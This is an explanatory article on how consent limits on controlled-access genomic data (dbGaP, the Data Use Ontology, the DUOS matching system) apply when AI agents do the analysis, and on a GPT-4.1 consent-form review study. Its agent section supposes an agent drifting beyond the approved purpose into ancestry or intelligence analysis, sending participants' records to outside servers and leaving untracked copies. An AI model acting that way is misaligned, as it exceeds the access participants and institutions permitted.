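# AI agents and the use restrictions on controlled-access research data

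## How consent becomes a restriction on a dataset

Controlled-access data are research data that a repository releases only to named, approved users for a stated purpose. Much human genomic and health data is controlled this way because participants agreed to some uses and not to others. Researchers can now give the analysis of such data to AI agents, which are models that plan and carry out tasks in many steps, running code and calling tools. An agent working on controlled-access data has to stay within the participants' consent, but several documents usually separate the consent form from the files the agent opens.

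In a hypothetical example, the head of a university diabetes laboratory asks an agent to find out what predicts type 2 diabetes. The agent is given two datasets from the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP), which belongs to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). dbGaP collects data from NIH-funded studies and gives controlled access to the records of individual participants, according to the *dbGaP Modernization Update* (2026) from NCBI, the NIH center that maintains the database. One dataset comes from a heart study whose participants agreed to health research of any kind. The other comes from a diabetes study whose participants agreed only to research on diabetes and related conditions. The laboratory and both studies are invented, but the rules that apply to them are real NIH rules.

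### From the consent form to the signed agreement

The team that runs the original study writes the consent form, and an ethics board (in the United States, an institutional review board, or IRB) approves it as part of the research plan. *The Data Tags Suite (DATS) model* (Alter, Gonzalez-Beltran and colleagues, 2020) describes what follows as a chain of agreements and notes that the terms of the consent apply to all future research with the data. But many forms don't mention future research. When a form doesn't address sharing, NIH's *Points to Consider in Developing Effective Data Use Limitation Statements* (2015) advises institutions to consider the original purpose of the research, whether asking the participants again is feasible, and what the participants understood. The written limit on some datasets is therefore based on an interpretation of the consent.

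When a study team submits its data, its institution must use an Institutional Certification to tell NIH what the consent allows. NIH's *About Institutional Certifications* explains that the IRB works with the investigator to check the certification against the consent, and then the investigator and a signing official, a senior person who can bind the institution to a contract, both sign it. In a multi-site study, one site may certify for all of them, relying on assurances from the others. This is convenient, but it can hide differences between the sites' consent forms. IRBs also differ in how they read consent. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing*, an older survey, reported wide variation in what IRBs required of researchers who wanted dbGaP data, though it could not separate differences between IRBs from differences between the requested datasets.

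The certification includes the data use limitation, which states how others may use the dataset. The consent form's wording is condensed most at this step. NIH offers a few standard categories, and dbGaP's registration system fills in standard text for the one the institution picks, which the institution can then edit. "General research use" permits any research, including, in NIH's examples, studies of intelligence and personality. "Health/medical/biomedical" permits research on any disease, but excludes traits such as intelligence, and excludes ancestry unless it has a clear relationship to disease. "Disease-specific" permits research on one disease or related conditions, and "other" allows free text. NIH's *Data Submission Certification*, the parallel form for non-genomic data, reduces the consent terms shared by each group of participants to one row, with a category and six optional tick-boxes.

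In the example, the heart study becomes "health/medical/biomedical" and the diabetes study becomes "disease-specific". Neither label is wrong. But the second leaves open whether obesity counts as a related condition, or kidney failure, or dementia, and any explanation that the original team gave its participants on that point has gone. (Short labels do have a use: the Data Use Ontology, or DUO, turns them into codes that software can match.)

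The head of the diabetes laboratory, as principal investigator, writes a data access request that names the people who will use the data and describes the planned work in a research use statement of one or two paragraphs. NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP* restricts applications to permanent staff at the level of a professor or senior researcher. Students and postdoctoral fellows may work on the project but may not apply. A signing official at the laboratory's university then reviews and co-signs the request. In *Proposed Collection; 30-Day Comment Request* (2026), a notice about paperwork, NIH estimates that about 1,100 investigators each file four such requests a year, and that each request takes the investigator 45 minutes and the signing official 30. The request leaves out the detail of the analysis. If a person will do the analysis, somebody already has much of that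 detail in mind, but if an agent will do it, the detail may not exist yet, because the agent will work out its steps after the approval.

A data access committee decides whether a request fits the dataset's use restrictions. Each dataset has its own committee, so the laboratory may have to apply to two. *Simplifying research access to genomics and health data with Library Cards* (Cabili, Carey and colleagues, 2018) separates checking that the applicant is a legitimate researcher from checking that the project is compatible with the restrictions that come from consent. The committee can approve the request, reject it, or return it for revision. At NIH, one of the most common reasons for rejection is a research use statement that doesn't match the data use limitation.

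*Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* (Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 35 committee members around the world. Of these, 63% said they often or always consulted the original consent form when assessing a request, and 37% said they rarely or never did. Ten of the 35 named disagreement within the committee about what the terms allow as a common cause of delay. The sample is small, and some respondents came from a working group on committee standards that three of the authors lead, so they may be more careful reviewers than most. Reviewers who don't check the consent form won't catch a mistake in the certification, because they can compare the request only with the short category.

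The agreement takes effect on approval. For dbGaP, this is the Data Use Certification between the principal investigator, the investigator's institution and NIH. An addendum lists each dataset's data use limitation. NIH also allows the data to be used only for the project described in the request. The heart study's participants agreed to research on any disease, but this laboratory may study only what it described in its two paragraphs about diabetes.

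Agreements of this kind also add conditions that participants never saw. Alter and colleagues mention rules on encryption, keeping data off the internet, and showing the data provider a paper before publication. They also note that university officials typically sign on both sides. The person who types the request to the agent may therefore have signed nothing and be working under terms that came from four or five other people.

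### Limits on purpose, people, place and time

The diabetes study's restriction limits the purpose for which the data can be used. Other restrictions limit who can hold the data, whatever they do with it. For example, *Consent Codes* (Dyke, Connor and colleagues, 2022) lists "not-for-profit use only", which confines a dataset to not-for-profit organizations. It lists "non-commercial use only" separately, as a restriction on how the data is used. A company doing pure research might meet the non-commercial restriction but would fail the not-for-profit one.

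Some restrictions limit where the data may be stored and how they must be protected. According to the University of Maryland, Baltimore's summary of the rule, researchers who analyze NIH's controlled genomic data on a cloud service or another outside computer system must attest that the system meets NIST SP 800-171, a US government security standard. Some data holders go further and keep the data inside a secure research platform, where researchers do their analysis and exports are restricted or monitored. Other restrictions limit how long access lasts. NIH grants access for one year, after which the investigator must renew the project or close it.

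Some of these limits are easier to check than others. A computer can check whether a date has passed and whether a user is on a list, and with some work it can establish which server a file is on. Purpose is harder to check, because the same regression on the same columns may be diabetes research or ancestry research, depending on why somebody runs it and what they do with the result.

### Why removing names does not remove the limits

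The use limitations on dbGaP datasets were always meant to apply to data without names. The submitting institution states them in the Institutional Certification, the same document in which it promises not to disclose participants' identities to the repository.

A purpose limit can be a promise to participants as well as a privacy measure. In *Knowing who to trust*, a study of genomics research in Africa, a malaria researcher explained that "the consent was that we were going to work on malaria", and that turning to other questions would betray the trust of the people who had agreed. This would be true even if no one could be identified from the data. US policy is similar. Columbia University (2026) tells its investigators that, for projects begun after January 25, 2015, they may generally produce genomic data from specimens only if the consent process explicitly discussed future use and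 broad sharing, even when the specimens are de-identified. In a draft policy, NIH (2025) lists explicit limits on later use and inadequate de-identification as separate reasons to consider controlling access to a dataset. The draft would require controlled access for all genomic data unless participants had explicitly consented to open sharing and the institution judged the risk very low, or a law or international agreement provided for open sharing.

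There is also a good privacy argument for restrictions, though people sometimes overstate it. A genome is itself identifying. *Assessing Privacy Vulnerabilities in Genetic Data Sets* describes a 2018 study in which researchers found an anonymous woman's surname by matching her genetic data to relatives in a public genealogy database. By one estimate it cites, a database that covers 2% of a population contains a third cousin of nearly everybody in that population. *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing* reports that in 2008 NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, withdrew access to genomic datasets after researchers showed that they could identify people even from aggregated results. However, *A decade of research on genetic privacy*, which reviews work at a Vanderbilt University center, judges the present risk in properly maintained databases to be not significant,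 though not trivial.

That judgment depends on the "properly maintained" condition. Combining datasets, as the laboratory has asked, raises the risk because details that are harmless separately can identify someone together. Identification can also happen without anyone intending it. *AgentDoxx* (2026) cites research by Ko and colleagues in which identity inference arose during ordinary analytical tasks, with no instruction to identify anyone.

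### What an agent does differently from a script

A conventional analysis script follows the same written steps every time it runs. A colleague can read it beforehand and compare it with the research use statement. An agent instead receives a goal and chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one.

An agent might start with a model that predicts diabetes from age, weight, blood sugar and genetic variants. It finds that ancestry accounts for some of the pattern and adjusts for it. This is routine, and the health-only limit on the heart study allows it. The agent may then pursue the ancestry pattern for its own sake and map where the participants' ancestors came from. Or it may find that the heart study recorded intelligence scores, test the same variants against those, and add a paragraph to its report. Under NIH's guidance, both uses fall outside the limit, though nobody decided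 to change the research question. Human analysts drift like this too, but they are slower, and they work under a principal investigator who has pledged that they know the terms. An agent can take many such steps before anyone checks its work.

The agent may also move data unintentionally. The program that runs its code can be on the university's own server while the model that chooses its steps runs on an AI company's servers. After each step, the program sends text to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. If the agent has just printed the first twenty rows of a table to see what the columns mean, that text includes twenty participants' records. A step that any analyst would take on a local machine therefore raises questions under both the limits on where the data may be held and the limits on who may receive it.

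An agent also writes files, and a long run can leave behind a merged table, a few filtered copies, a log with sample values in it, and perhaps a trained model. The merged table still contains data from the diabetes study's participants, and the limit on their data still applies, but the file may have a name like "combined_clean" that doesn't mention it. Alter and colleagues note that agreements set out how users must return or destroy data when the work ends, which is difficult to do with copies that nobody knows about.

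Whether a laboratory can responsibly hand this job to an agent comes down to three questions:

1. Can the agent read the limit and keep to it? It would have to find the restriction, understand a phrase like "related conditions", and go on applying it when the analysis takes a turn that the research use statement never foresaw.
2. Would anyone notice a breach? NIH relies heavily on researchers to report their own violations, and NIH acknowledges a recommendation from the US Government Accountability Office that it monitor compliance proactively and comprehensively.
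3. Who answers for it? The agreement binds a university and its named researchers, and it may be that none of them chose the step that broke it.

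## The Data Use Ontology: restrictions as codes a program can match

Before an agent can keep to a limit such as "diabetes and related conditions", somebody has to decide what the phrase covers. With the Data Use Ontology (DUO), people make that decision once, when a dataset enters a repository, and software does the rest. A curator attaches codes to the dataset, an applicant describes the planned research in the same codes, and a program compares the two. (An ontology in this sense is a vocabulary that also records how its terms relate to each other, which lets software work out that research on melanoma is research on cancer.)

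The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), which writes standards for sharing genomic and health data, approved DUO in 2019. GA4GH explained that every institution words its consent forms differently, so committees have to check each request by hand against the dataset's terms. The committees typically take two to six weeks to reply.

### From Consent Codes to DUO

DUO grew out of the categories that dbGaP offers to institutions submitting data. Those categories date from 2011 and 2012, according to EBISPOT's *DUO*, the documentation that a team at the European Bioinformatics Institute keeps with the ontology's files. Software could do little with the categories because the list did not record that disease-specific research is a kind of health research, and the disease names were often free text.

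In 2016 Dyke and colleagues published the first Consent Codes, a list of 19 abbreviations. They had reviewed NIH's guidance, surveyed the conditions on datasets at the Broad Institute (a genomics research center in Massachusetts) and in the European Genome-phenome Archive, and consulted scientists through GA4GH. Each dataset gets exactly one primary category, which sets the broad purpose, plus any secondary categories and requirements that apply. A secondary category, such as "genetic studies only", narrows the permitted research. A requirement adds a condition the user must meet, such as ethics approval, or limits use of the data to a particular region, project or period.

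Dyke and colleagues chose to permit methods research by default, which matters a good deal for agents because they write software as they work. Methods research develops software and statistics instead of studying a disease. A dataset is open to general methods research unless it carries the code NMDS, which confines methods work to the dataset's other limits. Dyke and colleagues reasoned that methods research poses less risk to participants because researchers aren't interpreting a particular person's genes, though the resulting methods may serve purposes well beyond the original study. Descriptions of research projects often overlook this kind of work, yet it accounted for 26% of the 945 applications for one collection of genetic data up to 2011.

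DUO turned the Consent Codes into a formal ontology and later took in terms from a more detailed scheme, the Automatable Discovery and Access Matrix. Lawson, Cabili and colleagues (2021), in *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets*, divide its terms into two kinds. Permissions set out the research that a dataset allows. Modifiers add requirements, limits or prohibitions inside that boundary. Each term has a permanent number:

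| Code | Identifier | Kind | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, general research use | DUO:0000042 | Permission | Research of any kind |
| HMB, health/medical/biomedical | DUO:0000006 | Permission | Health research, but not the study of ancestry |
| DS, disease-specific | DUO:0000007 | Permission | Research on a disease, which a second code names |
| NCU, non-commercial use only | DUO:0000046 | Modifier | No commercial use |
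| NMDS, no general methods research | DUO:0000015 | Modifier | Methods research only within the other limits |

The permanent numbers address the ambiguity of abbreviations. In the 2016 list, GRU covered health, medical and biomedical research plus the study of ancestry, which is narrower than NIH's category of the same name, so two repositories could use the same three letters for different permissions. DUO's editors may not change what a number means. If they want a different meaning, they have to retire the term and issue a new number.

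It is unclear which release is current. Ontobee's *Data Use Ontology*, an entry in a public ontology browser, points to the February 23, 2021 release, while OntoLearner's *Data Use Ontology (DUO)*, an entry in a software library's catalog, dates the last update to February 17, 2025. The identifiers in the table mean the same thing either way.

By February 2021, repositories had attached DUO codes to more than 200,000 datasets, but 203,900 of these came from a Japanese biobank network that counts every sample as a dataset. The other repositories in the census had about 2,500 between them. Researchers had also been slow to search by code. Of the people who applied for the Sanger Institute's cancer genome data between April and October 2020, 2.6% had used the European archive's DUO search tool to find it.

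### How a program finds a match

The Broad Institute built a program that does the matching, the Data Use Oversight System (DUOS). For a study of a particular disease, the procedure runs as follows:

1. A curator codes the dataset. If the consent limits research to a disease, the curator picks that disease from Mondo, an ontology that arranges diseases from broad to narrow.
2. The applicant codes the study: which disease it concerns, and whether it is commercial, develops methods, investigates ancestry or uses the data as a comparison group.
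3. The program finds the study's disease in Mondo and collects every broader disease above it.
4. It accepts the dataset's permission if the code is GRU or HMB, or if the code is DS and the disease attached to it is either the study's own disease or one of the broader ones.
5. It checks the modifiers. A single conflict is enough to exclude the dataset.

The program searches in one direction, from the study's disease to the broader categories that contain it. A lung cancer study matches a dataset consented for cancer research, but a general cancer study doesn't match one consented only for lung cancer, because it might look at other tumors. Applicants therefore have to describe their purpose as specifically as they can.

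The permission codes form the same kind of hierarchy, with DS below HMB and HMB below GRU. *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* (Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues, 2022) explains how a reasoner, a program that draws conclusions from an ontology's logical definitions, uses this hierarchy. Because the ontology defines HMB as a subclass of GRU, the reasoner infers that a research purpose coded HMB fits any dataset coded GRU. If there are no other conditions, DUOS would approve the request.

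The diabetes laboratory is studying type 2 diabetes, so the program would climb the disease tree from there to diabetes and accept the diabetes study's data. It would also accept the heart study's data because of the HMB code. The words "related conditions" are harder to apply, because the tree records which diseases are kinds of which. Obesity is related to diabetes but isn't a kind of it, so a program that follows the tree should turn an obesity study away from a dataset tagged only "diabetes". A study of kidney failure might or might not be accepted, because a disease can have several parents in the tree, and a kidney disease that Mondo's editors had also filed under diabetes would match. Whether the participants' consent covered that study would then depend on a classification decision the editors had made for other reasons.

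A curator can attach further diseases to the dataset, but then the curator is deciding what "related" means. With a code, every applicant at least gets the same answer, whereas committees reach inconsistent decisions on the phrase a disease "and related conditions", according to Lawson and colleagues.

EBISPOT's documentation gives separate rules for other purposes. A study of ancestry matches only GRU datasets. A researcher who needs a comparison group for an unrelated disease can use GRU and HMB datasets unless a modifier forbids it. Methods development matches any dataset without NMDS, and a dataset with NMDS only if the study's disease fits the dataset's. Participants who gave data only for diabetes research may not expect that, unless a curator added NMDS, their data are open to anyone building general-purpose statistical software.

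If the laboratory's agent switched from studying diabetes to mapping its participants' ancestry, the match would fail for both datasets, but only if somebody ran it again with the new purpose. DUOS compares a dataset's codes with the purpose declared in a request and does not monitor the analysis afterwards. An agent could in principle repeat the check whenever its task changed, but it would first have to recognize the change, and the codes do not help it do that.

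### DUOS against the committees

Moran Cabili, Jonathan Lawson and colleagues tested DUOS in *Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight* (2021). Using a selection of datasets from the Broad Institute's repository, they were able to express 118 of 123 dataset limits (96%) and all 52 applicants' proposals in DUO codes. They then compared DUOS's decisions with the data access committee's manual decisions and found agreement in every case. Rahimzadeh and colleagues put the number of requests compared at 51.

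The result is good, but the test was small. With 51 agreements out of 51, the true disagreement rate could still be nearly 6% at 95% confidence. The Broad Institute had also built the program and supplied the datasets and the committee. EBISPOT describes a trial of DUOS in which committee members judged requests in parallel with the program and gave feedback that was used to improve it. If some of those improvements came before the comparison, the perfect score partly reflects tuning to one committee's habits.

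DUOS and the committee can also agree with each other and both be wrong about what participants consented to, if the institution certified the wrong category and the committee doesn't check the consent form.

Rahimzadeh and colleagues still make a fairness argument for automation. They say a fair procedure needs independent criteria for the right outcome and a process that guarantees that outcome. The participants' consent and the access agreements supply the criteria, and software applies them identically to everyone. The argument is convincing for the decision to grant access. However, their description of the right outcome also includes researchers using the data only for approved purposes, and a program whose role ends when access begins can't guarantee that. They recommend only that software support committees, whose members would then have more time for difficult requests, such as those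 that could harm a community.

Committee members seem to want the software mainly for its records. In the survey by Lawson and colleagues, 86% named record-keeping and auditability as a benefit, compared with 71% for consistency and 63% for speed. A record of each coded request would also help an investigator compare what a laboratory had proposed with what its agent did.

NHGRI, NIH's genome research institute, reported in 2023 that four NIH committees had tested DUOS to varying extents. According to a later NHGRI page, researchers can now use DUOS to request controlled-access datasets on AnVIL, the institute's cloud platform. The institute calls the system semi-automated, and the committees retain oversight.

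In *Aligning NIH's existing data use restrictions to the GA4GH DUO standard*, Lawson, Ghanaim and colleagues (2023) tested whether DUO can express the limits that NIH datasets already carry. They took the public details of 2,425 studies in dbGaP as of October 2021. These studies contained 3,598 consent groups (sets of participants who share the same terms), and the team assigned DUO codes and disease terms to each group's limitation by hand. On the first pass, 91% fitted and roughly 5% were unclear. Five experts, mostly chairs of NIH committees, reviewed the unclear ones, which raised the share that fitted to 93%. Another 3% fitted partly and 3% not at all.

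That is high coverage, and most of it comes from the three basic permissions, with about 1,400 groups coded as GRU, 800 as HMB and 1,300 as disease-specific. Coverage ranged from 98% at the National Cancer Institute to 87% at NHGRI, and tended to be lower for committees with few datasets. A leader of the GA4GH group that maintains DUO organized the mapping, so a more skeptical team might have counted fewer limits as equivalent. The institutions that wrote the limits didn't confirm the translations, and the paper leaves it to NIH to decide who has the authority to do so.

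### Three datasets and two applicants

Suppose a repository holds three datasets. Dataset A carries GRU. Dataset B carries HMB and NCU, which limit it to non-commercial health research. Dataset C carries DS with the disease term for diabetes. A company requests all three for a breast cancer study that it hopes will lead to a product.

A matches because it allows any research and has no commercial limit. The study passes B's HMB check because breast cancer research is health research, but B doesn't match because the study is commercial and fails the NCU check. C has no commercial limit, but it doesn't match because breast cancer is not a kind of diabetes.

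If a university proposes the same study with no commercial purpose, A and B both match. C still fails, regardless of the university's status or motives.

Whether B excludes the company depends on how a committee reads the restriction. According to Lawson and colleagues' 2021 paper, some committees have read a ban on "commercial use" as excluding companies, while others have read it as excluding commercial purposes, regardless of who the applicant is. For this, the 2016 Consent Codes had only the not-for-profit restriction. *Powering up data discovery and access using the Data Use Ontology*, from the cohort data-sharing project CINECA, reports that feedback from an African genomics program led to new DUO terms that separate the type of organization from the purpose of the use.

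DUOS's documented search rule merges "commercial purpose" and "by a commercial entity" back into one category, and a study in that category matches only datasets with neither restriction. A company doing pure research would therefore not find B. The opposite mistake is also possible. A university that plans to license its results may not think of its study as commercial, and if it doesn't declare a commercial purpose, the program will let it through.

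### Pooling the datasets

The diabetes laboratory asked its agent to combine two datasets, which makes their separate codes harder to apply. If the university merges A and B into one table, any analysis of the whole table uses data from B's participants, who allowed only non-commercial health research. The merged table is therefore limited to that use, even though A alone was open to anything. Adding C would limit it further, to non-commercial diabetes research.

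In general, pooled data can be used only for purposes that every source permits, and every source's conditions apply. If P(A) is the set of purposes that A permits, the pool permits P(A) ∩ P(B) ∩ P(C), and its conditions are the union of the conditions on A, B and C.

| Study | A | B | C | A and B pooled | All three pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, company | Yes | No | No | No | No |
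| Breast cancer, university | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Type 2 diabetes, company | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Type 2 diabetes, university | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ancestry, university | Yes | No | No | No | No |

This rule is an inference that appears in neither EBISPOT's documentation nor the 2021 paper on DUO. Lawson and colleagues come closest when they remark that the codes support linking data through "common data use profiles", which is consistent with the rule. The inference is safe, though, because without the rule a participant's limit would lapse when somebody copied their row into a larger file.

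Under this rule, a small dataset can restrict the use of a much larger one. Adding 500 people from C to 50,000 from A limits the merged table to diabetes research, although A alone was open to any research. Two disease-specific datasets may have no permitted use in common. Conditions from the Consent Codes list combine in different ways. If two sources have time limits, the earlier one applies to the pooled data. If each source restricts use to a region, the work has to happen where the regions overlap. If each restricts use to a different institution, nobody can hold the merged table.

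A researcher who records each row's source in a column can later separate the rows from A and use them under A's terms alone. This stops working once the agent has computed something from all the rows together, such as a set of model weights, because nobody can then remove C's contribution. An agent that merges files would need to carry each source's codes along with the data and check the combined limits before the merge.

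### What the codes leave out

In the comparison, 112 of NIH's limitations had no DUO equivalent. Of these, 41 named an area of research instead of a disease, such as aging, smoking or the human microbiome. Another 40 named a mixed group of disorders that the disease ontology doesn't treat as one family, such as craniofacial or addictive disorders. A further 16 used a clinical condition or a bodily feature, such as mammographic density. The partial matches often combined a disease with a broader idea. For example, Mondo has a term for brain disease but none for "brain health".

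Lawson and colleagues report no plans to extend DUO for these cases. Many come from older consent forms written without broad sharing in mind, and they argue that some contain logical errors that a standard shouldn't copy. That policy is reasonable for a standard, but the 112 limits still apply, and a program that encounters one has to pass it to a person.

The vocabulary is deliberately short. The 2021 paper argues that a list covering every combination of conditions would never stop growing, and that repositories can exchange terms only if there are few of them. People with rare diseases worried that DUO had no way to represent their diseases. The paper replies that general codes such as GRU and HMB already permit research on rare diseases, and make discoveries more likely by admitting more researchers. This is a good reply to participants who want more research on their disease, but not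 much of one to those who wanted their data used only for that research.

Data agreements contain duties that the Consent Codes don't cover. Alter and colleagues give the examples of a promise not to re-identify participants and lists of statistics that researchers shouldn't publish, such as a table cell that describes one person. An agent could pass every DUO check and then print such a cell in its report. EBISPOT warns that nobody has validated DUO as a compliance tool for any legal framework, including the European Union's data protection law, and that DUO has no terms for many of that law's concepts, such as the rights of the people whose data are used.

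DUO's terms also describe their conditions only in text and do not explicitly mark them as permissions, prohibitions or obligations, as Pandit and Esteves point out in *Enhancing Data Use Ontology (DUO) for Health-Data Sharing*. A person can tell that "non-commercial use only" is a prohibition, but a program can apply it only if a programmer has written it into the matching rules, as the Broad Institute's programmers did for DUOS. Another team could write the rule differently and get different answers from the same DUO code.

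EBISPOT's documentation describes no code that permits or forbids analysis by an AI system. Users' requests for new terms from 2021 and 2022 concern other things, such as a duty to acknowledge the source of the data. The closest existing codes are NMDS, which might apply to training a model, and the restriction to approved users, which leaves unclear whether an agent is a user or a tool. Participants have no standard code for refusing to let an AI company's model process their records.

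### Proposed repairs

The simplest remedy is to write consent forms with clauses that match DUO codes, so that nobody has to translate the forms years later. GA4GH approved guidance for this in 2020, including model clauses that correspond to DUO terms. This approach avoids what the 2023 comparison calls the ethical risk of reinterpreting a form after people have signed it, but it doesn't help with data that repositories already hold.

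Pandit and Esteves propose keeping DUO's terms and expressing their logic in the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a general language for stating what people may do with digital material. An ODRL policy consists of permissions, prohibitions and duties, with constraints on each. For dataset B, the policy would permit use for health research and separately prohibit commercial use, so a program wouldn't have to infer the prohibition from the name of a code. Pandit and Esteves wrote such rules for DUO's concepts and built a demonstration that matches requests to datasets and generates an agreement from the result. The demonstration shows that the translation is possible, but not whether the program would reach the same decisions as a committee.

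The Digital Use Conditions model is meant for people who would find ODRL too difficult. Jeanson, Gibson and colleagues (2024), in *Getting your DUCs in a row*, developed it with a task force of more than 40 people from a rare disease research consortium. It breaks each condition into up to four parts:

- a neutral term, such as "commercial use", which can come from DUO or another vocabulary
- a rule, which is "obligatory", "permitted", "forbidden" or "no requirement"
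- a scope, which is all or part of the collection
- an optional detail, such as a disease, a country or a number of months

Dataset B would need two statements, one permitting health research and one forbidding commercial use, both for the whole dataset. A promise not to re-identify anyone could be a third, written in free text if no vocabulary has a term for it. The model also has a field where a data holder can declare whether all unstated uses are forbidden or permitted. If they are forbidden, a diabetes-only dataset would no longer be open by default to general methods research.

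The model has no way to link one condition to another. A biobank that wants to allow commercial research in some countries but only non-commercial research in others has to write two separate profiles. Jeanson and colleagues tried adding logical links such as "and" and "or" but dropped them because they confused users and allowed the same policy to be written in several ways. More than 13 groups that run biobanks and patient registries helped test and refine the design for over a year, and two European data projects are building it into their systems.

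Those tests covered describing the conditions for whole biobanks and registries. They did not cover automated triage of access requests, for which DUOS has at least some evidence from its 51 cases. Jeanson and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect perfect interpretation from an unsupervised machine. The free text that makes their model flexible also brings back some of the ambiguity that codes were supposed to remove. Somebody still has to turn each old consent form or contract into a profile, and Jeanson's team has begun experimenting with large language models for that work.

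## A test of GPT-4.1 on 926 consent forms

Someone has to read the consent form before anyone can attach codes to old data. At Boehringer Ingelheim, a German drug company, specialists do this by hand for clinical trials, because the company can reuse trial data only as the participants agreed. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse*, Amugongo, Schaller and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4.1 could do the first reading. The team, from Boehringer and the Munich firm Staburo, ran the model on 926 unsigned forms inside Boehringer's systems. They posted a preprint in March 2026 and published the peer-reviewed version in October.

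### How the tool reads a form

A typical form has at least 15 pages. The tool cuts it into chunks of 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and turns each chunk into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each question, it runs one search for the five chunks closest in meaning to the question and another for the five that share the most keywords with it. GPT-4.1 receives the question and the chunks from both searches, and answers from that text. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, is meant to stop a model from making things up.

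Of the 21 questions, four concern who may receive the data, such as independent outside researchers. Twelve concern purposes, such as studying the trial disease and related conditions, or learning about any medicine. Three concern how long the company may keep the data or the link to participants' identities, one concerns genomic information, and one concerns any other restriction on reuse. For the questions on recipients and purposes, the model can answer "yes", "no" or "not mentioned", and "no" means that the form explicitly forbids the use. The other five allow only "yes" or "no", so "no" also covers forms that don't mention the subject. The model must quote a supporting passage and explain its reasoning.

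Specialists answered the same questions, and the team counted how often the model agreed with them. The tool took about two minutes per form, compared with seven for a manual review.

### Accuracy per question and per form

On the first 438 forms, the model's answers were right 81.6% of the time. The team then tested it on 488 other forms. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Enhanced GPT-4.1 to Support Clinical Trial Informed Consent Review* (2026), the preprint, gives 89.5% for these and presents the gain as the result of better prompts. The journal version shows that the team revised the prompts three times while working through the 488 forms:

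| Prompts | Forms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89 | 84.0% |
| After the first revision | 14 | 82.3% |
| After the second revision | 281 | 90.7% |
| After the third revision | 104 | 92.1% |

Better prompts probably helped, but each round used different forms, so some of the gain may come from easier forms. The third revision also put a sentence from the validation forms into the prompt as an example, and Amugongo and colleagues acknowledge that this may not carry over to forms with different wording.

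GPT-4.1 answered every question correctly on only 186 of the 488 forms (38%). If errors were independent, 89.5% accuracy on each of the 21 questions would make about 10% of forms perfect. The actual share is higher because errors cluster. The 1,071 wrong answers all fell in 302 forms, about three and a half per form. For 90% of forms to be perfect under independence, the model would need 99.5% accuracy on each question.

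A particular project depends on only some of the 21 answers. The diabetes laboratory would mainly need to know whether outside researchers may have the data, whether the consent covers related conditions, and whether there are other restrictions. The model's accuracy on those three questions was 89.5%, 88.9% and 71.1%. Again assuming independence, it has a 57% chance of getting all three right, which is better than 38% but far too low for an agent to rely on without a check.

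### Where the errors fall

The model did worst on the question about other restrictions. The specialists found such wording in 108 forms, and the model found it in ten of them, or 9.3%. It also reported restrictions in 43 forms that had none. Of the 53 forms it flagged, 19% had a restriction, compared with 23% of the forms it didn't flag, so the flags didn't help a reviewer find restrictions. The model scored 71% on this question, while answering "no" every time would have scored 78%.

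The prompt is partly to blame. GPT-4.1 was told to find sentences with "the same implied meaning" as a list of examples, according to the original prompts, which the preprint prints in full. One example requires an ethics committee to approve further research, which is a real restriction. Another only promises to keep personal information confidential unless the law requires access, a promise found in many consent forms. Amugongo and colleagues note that even human reviewers find restrictions hard to spot because they have no standard phrasing.

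Accuracy on this question rose from 48% in the first round to 84% in the last, but the model found only ten restrictions across all four rounds. So at least 77 of its 87 right answers in the last round were on forms without any.

An Egyptian form bars any other research use of the data unless a government ethics committee has first considered it. Several of the purpose prompts quote that sentence as an example of "not mentioned". The choice is understandable, because the sentence neither plainly permits nor flatly refuses other uses, but it leaves the condition out of the purpose answers. The condition can then be recorded under only one other question, and the model missed more than 90% of cases on that question.

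On the other questions, the model was much better at recognizing permission than at recognizing silence:

| Use or recipient | Right when the form permits it | Right when the form doesn't mention it | Right when the form forbids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study the trial disease and related conditions | 335 of 341 (98%) | 92 of 139 (66%) | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Study any disease | 197 of 221 (89%) | 210 of 231 (91%) | 27 of 36 (75%) |
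| Learn about any medicine | 272 of 282 (96%) | 88 of 192 (46%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Share with the sponsor, its affiliates or contractors | 409 of 418 (98%) | 25 of 67 (37%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| Share with independent outside researchers | 270 of 314 (86%) | 147 of 149 (99%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |

Fourteen forms refused reuse for medicines in general, and the model recognized the refusal in four of them (28.6%). With so few forms, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 55%. The model handled other refusals better. Across the 16 questions that allowed three answers, the specialists recorded 205 refusals and the model recognized 168 of them (82%).

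Nearly half of all the errors came from questions that the form didn't settle. The model tended to answer "yes" or "no" anyway, and it supported the answer with a real passage from the form. The retrieval step had worked in the sense that the model didn't invent text, but the model read more into the text than was there. These results suggest that if the diabetes study's consent form had not mentioned related conditions, the model would have given the laboratory a definite answer, with a supporting quotation, about a third of the time.

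Results also varied by country. The model got every answer right on all ten Norwegian forms and 32 of 39 Polish ones, but on only six of 51 from South Korea and one of 15 from Japan. Amugongo and colleagues suggest that non-Latin scripts may be part of the reason. Scripts can't fully explain the variation, because the preprint's country figures show only nine of 32 British forms fully right, compared with eight of 13 from Taiwan. Forms from one country often share standard paragraphs, so misreading a single sentence may cause errors on dozens of them.

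### How far the results carry

All the forms came from one company's trials, and 47 of them were general templates. The prompts contain phrases from those forms and the company's own rulings on what they mean. For example, the third revision included the instruction that a promise not to use the data in another clinical trial is "not limiting". Another institution's reviewers might disagree. Consent language varies far more elsewhere. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) describes terms ranging from specific bans, such as one on re-identifying participants, to open-ended agreement to future research on health and disease.

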